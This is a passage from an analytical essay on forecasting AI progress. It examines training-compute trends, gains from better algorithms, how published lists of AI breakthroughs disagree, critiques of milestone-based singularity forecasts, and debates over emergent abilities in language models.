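The two AlphaGo models affect this result so strongly that Epoch AI left them out of its preferred estimate. With them included, growth appears faster before 2018 and slower afterwards, at 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI tentatively suggested that growth slowed because early experiments were small enough to scale up quickly on existing machines, while those beyond about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

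The compute used to train language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, but growth among the largest slowed to about fivefold a year once they caught up with the overall frontier around mid-2020. This supports the comparison between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, because for about three years language models used less compute than other models in the field had already used.

The trend has been fairly reliable. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at four- to fivefold growth a year gives between 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, and GPT-4 is estimated to have used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020.

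At these rates, the two halves of Besiroglu's claim don't match, because the years come from a shorter period than the compute. From AlexNet to Grok 3, compute rose nine orders of magnitude in about twelve and a half years. Three capabilities in that time is one every three orders of magnitude, but only one about every four years. If the count covers just the last ten years, the capabilities arrived about every three years, but compute grew by only about 2.4 orders of magnitude for each.

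### Credit for the last step

The problem of attribution is clearest with reasoning models. Patel cited them along with ChatGPT, which had taken only about 1% additional compute to make from a pre-trained model, and suggested that computer use and long-term agency might take just as little. Besiroglu replied that the last step seemed to need little compute only because so much was already in place.

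Patel accepted the history but argued that researchers in 2025 had a pre-trained model and ways of building on it, whereas those in 2015 had nothing to start from. Besiroglu expected that agency, too, would look fairly simple three or five years later, after a great deal of supporting work that nobody could yet see.

Patel and Besiroglu can both be right about reasoning, because Patel was counting only the compute used in the final step, while Besiroglu was counting the compute used in all the earlier training it built on. A forecast of agency depends on whether today's models already have most of what agency requires, and the amount of compute that reasoning took cannot settle that.

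Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling" is a rival description of the same events. Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay from 2024, attributes the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to three sources:

- Raw training compute grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000, or about three and a half to four orders of magnitude.
- Better algorithms added the equivalent of one or two more.
- Unhobbling made existing ability usable, through methods such as training on human feedback, letting a model work step by step, and giving it tools.

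The best evidence for unhobbling comes from cases where the base model stayed the same. On a set of METR's tasks for AI agents, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time. The version OpenAI post-trained for release reached 20%, and later post-training, tools and supporting software raised that to nearly 40%. In OpenAI's work on following instructions, people liked the answers of a small model trained on human feedback about as much as those of a model over 100 times larger without that training. This result is weaker evidence, because people can like an answer better even if producing it took no more ability.

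A few months before o1 came out, Aschenbrenner also suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to correct their errors and plan, so that they could think for much longer. OpenAI used a similar method for o1. Besiroglu would call the result a new capability and Aschenbrenner would call it the removal of a handicap, but the model's test scores are the same either way.

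Training compute also excludes the computation a model does while answering. Situational Awareness cites a 2021 study by Jones of the board game Hex, in which about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play made up for one order of magnitude less in training. A reasoning model can therefore gain ability by computing for longer before it answers, with no change in its training compute.

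Anthropic and OpenAI released figures in late 2026 that allow a closer comparison. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pre-training loss, the average error a model makes in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the losses for four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

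| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in pre-training loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text considerably better than GPT-4o but scored only ten points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

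The comparison favours Patel on the size of the last step. It doesn't test Besiroglu's claim about the foundations, because GPT-4o was already a strong base. A proper test would be to apply o3's reinforcement learning to a much weaker model, such as one the size of GPT-2, and measure how much that model improved. Equal loss also doesn't prove equal compute, since better data or methods can lower the loss too.

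### Why a fixed ability gets cheaper

Even if a capability needs a certain amount of compute when it first appears, later systems can usually reach it with less. Developers find better designs, choose better training data and waste fewer operations. Erdil and Besiroglu found in 2022 that the compute needed for a given score in image classification had fallen about threefold a year from 2012 to 2021, or more than 10,000-fold in total.

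Effective compute adjusts for gains from better methods, but the right multiplier is hard to estimate because developers tend to adopt new methods and scale up training runs at the same time.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separated the two with a simple equation. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a capability score *C* for each model, and related it to training compute *F*:

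*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

Here *k* is the gain in ability from extra compute, and *b* stands for the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within each of three Llama families from Meta. Models in one family share the same data and methods, so the differences between them should come from compute. The average was 0.168. With *k* fixed, they could calculate *b* for other models and see how fast it rose at the frontier, which was 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed ability:

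exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The table below shows how a sixfold yearly gain works out for GPT-4's ability. The last column converts a run that uses 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of actual compute, the estimate for GPT-4, into effective compute by the standard of March 2023.

| Date | Compute needed to match GPT-4 | Effective compute of a 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
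| March 2024 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| March 2025 | 5.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 7.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| March 2026 | 9.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 4.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

By March 2026, matching GPT-4 would take less than a third of the compute that OpenAI spent on GPT-3. Better methods alone would increase effective compute a thousandfold in just under four years. With fivefold yearly growth in actual compute as well, the same increase would take about two years.

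The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got a gain of about fivefold from the first Llama family, fourfold from Llama 2 and twentyfold from Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. If the gain in the example is fourfold, matching GPT-4 in March 2026 takes as much compute as training GPT-3 did, and if it is twentyfold, it takes less than training GPT-2 did. The Llama 3.1 estimate is high because extra compute seemed to help that family less, which leaves more of the progress to be explained by methods. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed and trusted its estimate less.

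They also tracked the models with the best methods for their size, whether or not those models were the most capable. By that measure, the yearly gain was about ninefold, with estimates ranging from threefold to fortyfold.

Some analysts instead measure how quickly small models catch up with an ability that a large model has shown. For models released from 2023 to 2025, this approach gives gains of about 16- to 60-fold a year. Critics object that later developers can train on the output of the earlier, larger model, and that newer models may have had more practice on the benchmarks or may use more computing while answering. The estimates also vary with the level of ability, from about twofold a year at one level to more than ten-thousandfold at another. Catch-up rates help to judge how soon an ability will spread, but they probably exaggerate how much the frontier advances because of better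 methods.

How much credit compute deserves depends heavily on which estimate is right. Suppose actual compute grows fivefold a year. Its share of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, is then:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Share due to compute |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Threefold | 59% |
| Sixfold | 47% |
| Ninefold | 42% |
| Fiftyfold | 29% |

Published estimates differ just as much. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI credited scale with about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade, while *My picture of the present in AI* credits better algorithms with perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress.

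There may be no fixed split between the contributions of compute and better methods, because some methods help much only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, but four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. A researcher with only as much compute as AlexNet used would then have had little reason to adopt it.

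The most plausible defence of Besiroglu's causal claim is that growing compute may have produced new capabilities partly by making it worthwhile to invent and use new methods. But if so, a capability doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of raw compute, and a gap of three orders of magnitude in compute between two past capabilities is weak evidence about the size of the next gap.

### Frontier models with smaller training runs

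Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 further weaken the evidence linking capability to the size of a training run. Most Claude models released that year used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Grok 3 had used more than four times that amount in early 2025. Kaplan attributed the Claude models' results to rapid progress in algorithms, which he said had driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years.

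Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that people had often overestimated the compute behind the company's models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the limit includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for larger runs behind the strongest models, such as Claude Fable. But Nesov also had to revise a guess of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for some of the smaller Claude Opus models. If outsiders have made similar errors about other models whose training compute is secret, growth in training compute since 2023 may have been slower than the published trend.

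Kaplan suggested that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a single run, 机器之心 reports. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

Compute can therefore produce new capabilities without appearing in the final training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

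(research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

If this is right, ten times as much compute for experiments makes the same researchers about 2.8 times as productive. The exponents are assumptions, but the reason for including compute is that researchers have to run experiments to find out which of their ideas work.

A company's total spending on compute can grow enormously while its individual training runs stay fairly small. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, for example, spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a yearly rate of close to $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times as much. Part of that paid for serving customers, so the total doesn't measure research spending alone. Still, a shortage of compute could delay the next capability by limiting experiments, even if the model that eventually has it needs no larger a training run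 than today's models.

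## Do different lists of breakthroughs agree?

Besiroglu's rate of one capability every three years is based on a list of three that he put together during a conversation. Rates from other people's published lists and estimates range from one breakthrough a year to one every thirteen years.

### The lists and their rates

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay from 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander names six landmark discoveries on the road to modern language models:

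- neural networks (1950s)
- the multi-layer perceptron, a neural network with extra layers between input and output (1967)
- modern deep learning (2010)
- the transformer and the large language model (2017)
- chatbots and reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the training behind ChatGPT (2022)
- chain of thought and test-time compute, the written-out steps and longer computation of reasoning models (2024)

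Alexander uses the dates to estimate how long the next discovery might take.

The AI researcher Jack Morris counts only four breakthroughs in *There are no new ideas in AI* (Freethink, 2025): deep neural networks (2012), transformers and language models (2017), RLHF (2022) and reasoning (2024). Unusually, Morris explains what the entries have in common, saying that each let developers train models on a new source of data at large scale. The sources were, in order, ImageNet's labelled photographs, text from the web, people's judgements of good writing, and automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers. But Morris seems to have picked the four breakthroughs first and found the pattern afterwards. Applied strictly, the same test would also admit AlphaGo Zero, which learned from millions of games against itself.

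The software entrepreneur Steve Newman (2025), in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, wrote that breakthroughs on the scale of transformers and reasoning models come only every few years. One reader replied that they came at least every five years. Another reply argued that if reasoning models were big enough to count, there had been seven in ten years:

- residual connections, which let signals skip layers and so make very deep networks trainable (about 2015)
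- transformers (2017)
- RLHF and modern methods of reinforcement learning (about 2017)
- the scaling hypothesis, the idea that models keep improving as developers make them larger (2016 to 2020)
- chain of thought (2022)
- very large mixture-of-experts models (2023 to 2024)
- reinforcement learning for reasoning (2024)

Ryan Greenblatt's estimate in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, November 2025) is much lower. He thought breakthroughs large enough to break the trend came closer to once every ten years than once every couple of years, at least for the automation of software engineering. He gave no list. He expected such breakthroughs to become rarer as the field grows, because each advance then makes less difference to the total. By this standard, an idea that counted as a breakthrough in 2012 might not count in 2026, even if it were just as good.

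Lists for general readers also vary. The World Economic Forum's *A short history of AI in 10 landmark moments* (2024) starts in 1950 with Theseus, a robotic mouse that learned its way through a maze. The Royal Institution's *10 AI milestones of the last 10 years* has the same number of entries but covers only a single decade.

The rates below divide the period each list covers by its number of entries.

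| List | Entries | Test for inclusion | One entry every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu, 2025 | 3 in about 10 years | None stated | 3 years |
| Alexander, 2026 | 6 since the 1950s | On the road to modern language models | 13 years (4 since 2010) |
| Morris, 2025 | 4 since 2012 | Opened a new source of data | 3 years |
| Reply to Newman, 2025 | 7 in 10 years | As big as reasoning models | 1.4 years |
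| Greenblatt, 2025 | No list | Breaks the existing trend | 10 years |
| World Economic Forum, 2024 | 10 since 1950 | None stated | 7 years |
| Royal Institution | 10 in 10 years | None stated | 1 year |

Part of the spread comes from the starting date, since lists that go back to 1950 include long stretches with few entries. But Greenblatt's estimate and the reply to Newman both describe recent AI research, and they differ by a factor of seven.

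### Which entries recur

The next table matches the entries of the four lists that describe technical advances, from 2010 on.

| Advance | Besiroglu | Alexander | Morris | Reply to Newman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | – | 2010 | 2012 | – |
| Game play | 2015–2020 | – | – | – |
| Residual connections | – | – | – | 2015 |
| Transformers and language models | Undated | 2017 | 2017 | 2017 |
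| Scaling hypothesis | – | – | – | 2016–2020 |
| RLHF and chatbots | – | 2022 | 2022 | 2017 |
| Chain of thought | – | Merged with reasoning | – | 2022 |
| Mixture of experts | – | – | – | 2023–2024 |
| Reasoning | Undated | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 |

Only language models and reasoning appear on all four lists. Even on these, Besiroglu's list matches the others only if a capability counts as the same thing as the method behind it. Confusing a capability with its method can also lead to different dates. For RLHF, the reply to Newman dates the technique, while Alexander and Morris date its use in making language models follow instructions and chat, which came five years later.

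Alexander and Morris agree on every entry since 2010, except that they date deep learning two years apart. They were likely to agree, because both worked backwards from today's language models. Neither list includes game play, because today's chatbots didn't develop from AlphaGo. Someone tracing the origins of AlphaGo in 2016 would have included tree search and might well have left out most work on language.

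Besiroglu and Morris both list about one breakthrough every three years, but their lists share at most two entries, so two people can get the same rate without agreeing on which breakthroughs occurred.

### How merging and splitting change the rate

Merging entries can shorten the seven-item list to three without changing the history it describes. Chain of thought and reinforcement learning for reasoning can become a single entry, as they more or less do in Alexander's list. The scaling hypothesis can join transformers, since the two together produced large language models. Residual connections and mixture of experts can join the transformers entry too, since they are also parts of network design. The remaining entries are language models, RLHF and reasoning, which works out to one breakthrough every 3.3 years.

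An entry can also be split into smaller advances, which a list could include or leave out. Researchers had used attention in machine translation for about three years before the transformer, and the transformer itself combined several new ideas. In one public contest to train a small language model quickly, entrants cut the training time 15-fold with 21 separate innovations. According to the newsletter TheSequence, the frontier models of 2026 still use the transformer, and their gains come from better data, longer context, tools, memory, stronger reinforcement learning and other improvements around it.

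Frontier training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude in the decade before Besiroglu spoke, so the same choice also determines the compute per breakthrough.

| Grain size | Breakthroughs in the decade | Years for each | Orders of magnitude for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to Newman | 7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| The same list after merging | 3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Greenblatt's rate | 1 | 10 | 7.2 |

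Dividing breakthroughs more finely need not change a forecast. If a forecaster splits every past breakthrough in two and does the same to every missing one, the rate and the number still to come both double, so the predicted date stays the same. The forecast becomes unreliable when past and missing breakthroughs are divided differently, which can easily happen because people divide the past with knowledge they lack about the future. In 2016, a forecaster might have listed translation, summarising, answering questions and writing in a given style as four separate abilities that machines needed. Language models then learned to do all four to a useful standard, and a forecaster in 2025 counts them as one unlock.

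Besiroglu's list of missing capabilities could get shorter in the same way. If one method turns out to supply both long-horizon coherence and agency, they may appear as a single entry in a later list. The list could also get longer if "full multimodal understanding" turns out to be several abilities that arrive years apart.

### What the three-item list leaves out

When Besiroglu spoke to Patel, he counted compute from AlexNet but left out image recognition, which AlexNet is famous for. He also left out at least five other abilities.

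| Omitted ability | Evidence that it arrived |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and the best system beat a trained annotator by 2015 |
| Speech recognition | Microsoft matched professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone conversations in 2016 |
| Translation | Neural networks began to overtake hand-designed systems in 2014, and transformers brought a further jump in 2017 |
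| Image generation | Generative adversarial networks appeared in 2014, and the public could turn text into convincing pictures by 2022 |
| Protein structure | DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures with near-laboratory accuracy in 2020 |
| Driving | Waymo opened rides without a driver to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |

Some of these do appear on other lists. TechTarget's *Modern AI evolution timeline shows a decade of rapid progress* singles out generative adversarial networks and Waymo's first 10 million self-driven miles. The Royal Institution's list treats the transformer as a step-change in translation and calls AlphaFold a breakthrough.

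Adding all six gives nine capabilities between AlexNet and early 2025, or about one every year and a half and one per order of magnitude of compute. That is three times Besiroglu's rate per order of magnitude. The objections that the six are narrower than language, or that driving is not remote work, apply at least as strongly to Go and Dota 2, and it is hard to state a rule that includes game play but excludes translation.

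### Milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet

Forecasters ran into the same difficulties a generation ago, with far longer lists. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), the physicist Theodore Modis tried to measure how quickly change had accelerated over the history of the universe. He began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics said that this choice could be biased, so he collected thirteen lists from sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Together the lists held 302 milestones, whose dates formed clusters, and he used the clusters to make a standard list of 28.

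Modis then needed a way to compare, say, the first multicellular life with the steam engine. He defined a milestone's importance as the amount of change it brought multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 were about equally important. If *I* is that shared importance and Δ*T* is the time to the next milestone, the change Δ*C* that a milestone brought is:

Δ*C* = *I* / Δ*T*

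Under the formula, a milestone followed by another after 50 years brought twice as much change as one followed by another after 100 years, whatever the events were. Because the formula calculates change from the gaps between listed events, any habit that makes people list recent events more densely looks like acceleration.

Modis kept only the biggest milestones to justify assuming that they were equally important, and cited the rule that 20% of items often account for 80% of the total. But that rule is evidence against equal importance, because where a few items dominate, the largest differ most from each other. In a typical distribution that follows the rule, the largest item is about two and a half times the size of the third largest. Besiroglu's argument has the same weakness, since it treats game play, language and reasoning as equal steps.

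The 28 points also gave very different forecasts depending on the curve fitted to them. An exponential curve implied that milestones would be five days apart within 25 years. An S-shaped curve, which levels off, fitted slightly better and put the next milestone 38 years away. Modis preferred the S-curve, but the futurist Ray Kurzweil used Modis's data in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* to argue that change was accelerating towards a "singularity" around 2045.

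Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) pointed out that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the present. Extended to 2005, the chart implied a major invention roughly every week. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* (2009) asked why the chart included personal computers but not spaceflight. The biologist PZ Myers observed that someone could trace a similar series of branchings for the ancestors of cows. A list that follows one line of descent to its current endpoint will make the whole history seem to lead there, and Alexander's road to modern language models is a list of this kind.

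*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) showed how the acceleration could come from the list makers alone. Suppose that people want to cover a very long history and also include recent events, so they spread their choices evenly over a scale on which each mark is ten times as long ago as the last. They might pick events from 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago. The gaps are then 90, 900 and 9,000 years. More generally, if each event lies *r* times as far back as the next one, and the nearer of two neighbours happened *t* years ago, then:

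gap = (*r* − 1) × *t*

A bias toward recent events would make the gaps between listed events shrink in proportion to their distance from the present, even if the real pace of events never changed. A straight line of this kind accounted for 70% of the variation in Modis's data. This result removes the main reason for trusting the pattern, but it doesn't prove that the list makers were biased, because a real acceleration could produce the same line.

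Alexander's list has a similar shape. Its four latest entries came 2, 4, 9 and 16 years before the essay, so each is roughly twice as far back as the one that followed it. The list then jumps back 43 years, from 2010 to 1967, and leaves out the 1986 work that popularised backpropagation, the learning algorithm used to train every modern language model. It's hard to think of anything those models depend on more, and a list written in 1990 would almost certainly have included it.

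Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, conceded much of this. Only twelve of the timelines were independent. Modis had supplied the dates for one himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. He wrote that fading memory of the distant past would be enough to explain the exponential pattern.

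The rate of milestones here also depended on how finely events were divided. Modis's last three milestones are clusters that contain 13 named items, among them the airplane, the transistor, Sputnik and the Internet. The twentieth century had one milestone every 33 years if each cluster counts as one, or about every eight years if each item counts separately.

Modis's own count changed quickly in his later work. Twenty years after his first article, he wrote that the exponential curve implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. He thought a cluster of advances in AI and other fields might supply the next one around 2033. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he already counted AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and moved the next one to about 2050. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) again ended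 the series with AI. That single entry includes Besiroglu's three unlocks, Morris's four breakthroughs and the seven in the reply to Newman.

Independent lists sometimes agree. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* reports that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov drew up a series of milestones without knowing of Kurzweil's, and that a curve very similar to the one for Kurzweil's series fits Panov's almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the lists are repeatable but weaker evidence that they are right, since two people who both remember the recent past better will make the same mistake.

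### How format and fame shape a list

The layout of a list can set its rate of breakthroughs in advance. Modis noticed that Sagan, who compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, seemed to report something for each box of the calendar instead of following the spacing of the events. KDnuggets' *Ten Years of AI in Review* (2023) is organized by year, so every year needs an entry. It even puts AlexNet under 2013, although its own text dates AlexNet's win to September 2012.

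Some breakthroughs stay famous longer than others. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and the website Digital Trends included the win among the biggest AI advances of the 2010s. TechTarget's timeline also includes Watson, alongside Siri, Alexa and AlphaGo. Alexander's list covers 2011 but omits Watson, which is reasonable for a list of the ancestors of later language models, since Watson's design had little influence on them. But answering open-ended quiz questions was a new capability at the time, and a forecaster counting unlocks in 2012 would probably have included it. ChatGPT may be more likely to stay on such lists, but nobody can check that while the people making them still use it every day.

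### Newman's case for a rough list

Even a rough list can show qualitative changes that a single score would hide. In the discussion of his post, Newman objected that people often treat AI ability as one number and forecast from how fast it rises. He wanted to draw attention to the particular qualitative changes needed to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity.

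Newman's indicators include progress on problems without clear right answers, agents that can plan over many hours in open settings, resistance to scams and trickery, and useful work that doesn't fit in a chat window. His example of such work is preparing a marketing campaign, which would require an AI to search a company's files for information about its products, audience and past results. He also expected AGI to need breakthroughs in continuous learning and in using outside knowledge, such as notes that a system keeps and revises for itself.

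An average score can rise for years while one of these abilities stays near zero, and the missing ability can then limit the value of all the rest. Newman illustrates this with a worker who can hand half of a job to AI. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *p* at one half and *s* at 10, the worker gets 1.8 times as much done. Raising *s* to 1,000 increases this only to just under 2 times. A benchmark of tasks from the half of the job that was sped up would show an enormous gain, but explaining why output had barely risen would require looking at the other half.

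This is a good argument for keeping a list of what AI cannot yet do, but it gives much less support for a rate of breakthroughs. Newman's post contains several rates: a breakthrough every few years, one major breakthrough in the 22 months between GPT-4 and o3, and two examples, transformers and reasoning models, seven years apart. Newman also warned that steady progress might cross an unseen threshold and look like a breakthrough, in which case the count would mix two different kinds of event. When readers challenged the numbers, he declined to defend them or his definition of a breakthrough, and said he would love to see someone attempt a more rigorous analysis.

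### What a reliable catalog would need

A more rigorous analysis would start with criteria written down before anyone looks at the candidates: how broad an ability must be, which rule dates its arrival, and whether methods count. The candidates should come from a source that doesn't depend on memory, such as a list of every task on which researchers published results over the period. Several raters would then judge each candidate separately, without knowing which forecast the catalog was for.

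The raters' agreement also needs the right measure. Suppose that two raters judge 50 candidates. Both accept six, both reject 38, and each accepts three that the other rejects. They agree on 44 out of 50, or 88%. But each rejects most candidates, so they would agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

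Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Each rater accepts 18% of the candidates, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.18² + 0.82², or about 0.70. This gives a κ of about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Given this result, a forecaster should calculate the rate from each rater's list separately and report the spread.

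Research on science in general offers a model for the fixed criterion. Linzhuo Li, Yiling Lin and Lingfei Wu used a measure called the disruption index to look for breakthroughs in more than 40 million journal articles (summarised in Complexity Digest, 2025). The index compares three groups of later papers: *a* papers that cite the new work but none of its sources, *b* papers that cite both, and *c* papers that cite only the sources.

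*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

The index approaches 1 when later researchers cite the new work and stop citing what it was built on. Anyone who applies it to the same data gets the same score, whatever they think of the work. But it would suit a list of methods better than a list of capabilities, and it would miss advances that companies keep secret. It also can't be applied to a recent paper until years of citations have accumulated.

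We found no catalog of AI breakthroughs that has fixed criteria, independent raters and a published measure of agreement, though one may exist. None of the AI lists compared here has more than one of these. The closest is a catalog of emergent abilities in language models, which applies a written definition to test scores.

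## Do language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a survey by researchers mostly at Google, popularized the claim that language models suddenly gain abilities as they grow. The survey called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted the ability. The idea goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", which argued that complex systems can have properties that knowledge of their parts does not predict.

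If an ability appeared suddenly as models grew, it could be matched to the amount of compute at which it appeared, which is roughly what Besiroglu's argument requires. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how many of these jumps are real.

### Thresholds in training compute

Wei and colleagues compared models from the same family, which share a design but differ in size. They plotted each model's score on a task against its training compute and looked for scores that stayed near random guessing up to some size, then rose well above it. In most tests, the instructions included a few solved examples, and the model then answered a new question without further training.

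The table gives some of the thresholds they list. Each threshold is the compute of the smallest model that showed the ability. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models, and Gopher is DeepMind's.

| Ability | Smallest model that showed it | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers better by writing out the working (after extra training) | LaMDA, 40 million weights | 8.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
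| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher, 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Solving mathematical word problems better by writing out steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Answering misleading questions truthfully | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
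| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

These figures are imprecise because OpenAI trained GPT-3 in only eight sizes, with none between 13 and 175 billion weights. The larger of these two models took about 14 times as much compute as the smaller, and the ability to add four-digit numbers could have appeared anywhere in that gap. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a 14-fold increase takes between a year and a half and two years, which is a large error when dating unlocks three years apart.

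Wei and colleagues also warned that a threshold is "not an immutable property of the ability", because better data or a better design can lower it. In their results, the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored near chance on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. A PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better, although it used slightly less compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Training a model to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only models with more than 68 billion weights, but another group later got a similar effect with 11 billion.

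The last row of the table, the test of word meanings, has a different history. GPT-3 failed this test, and its designers suspected that the cause was its architecture, since GPT-3 reads text in only one direction. PaLM reads text in the same way and passed with about eight times as much compute. People who thought the ability needed a new method were wrong in this case, because extra scale was enough.

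### A catalog of 137 abilities

Later in 2022, Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* collected every example found by then. The list consists of 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 topics from MMLU (a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, from law to physics), seven other tasks, and 12 ways of prompting or training a model that help only when the model is above a certain size.

The list has 137 abilities, and its smallest and largest models are about four and a half orders of magnitude apart in compute. That makes about 30 abilities per order of magnitude, or roughly 90 times Besiroglu's rate of one every three orders of magnitude. "Hindu knowledge" and "high school macroeconomics" are much smaller unlocks than fluent language, but both fit the 2022 definition. Like counts of breakthroughs, this one also depends on how finely the items are divided. If all of MMLU counts as one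 ability, the list shrinks to 87.

The catalog is still better documented than the lists of breakthroughs, because Wei and colleagues published how they classified all 210 BIG-Bench tasks, including those that showed no jump.

| How scores changed with model size | BIG-Bench tasks |
|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 |
| Jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
| Jumped only with PaLM | 42 |
| Stayed near random in every model | 45 |
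| Fitted none of these patterns | 40 |

About a third of the tasks therefore showed a jump. Two authors judged the tasks together, so the table cannot show how often independent raters would agree. They found no clear rule for which tasks jump. The share of emergent tasks was high for analogies and social reasoning. It was fairly low for arithmetic, even though some of the earliest examples of emergence came from arithmetic.

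Two programming tests were among the tasks that every model failed. Yet Codex, which had extra training on code, could already write short programs after about one-fiftieth of the compute used to train the largest PaLM model. Codex was given different programming tests, so the comparison is loose. Still, a reader of the catalog in 2022 could have concluded that programming needed far more compute, when extra training on code had already produced the ability.

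### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Exact match, a common scoring rule, gives a model a point only if every token of its answer is right. Multiple-choice grading gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. Under either rule, a model can improve a great deal before its score changes.

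Suppose that a model's average error per token, its loss, falls smoothly as the number of weights *N* grows:

loss = (*N*/*c*)<sup>α</sup>, where *c* is positive and α is negative

The chance of getting one token right is then *p* = exp(−loss), which also rises smoothly. If an answer has *L* tokens and each is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. The expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*). For an answer of ten tokens:

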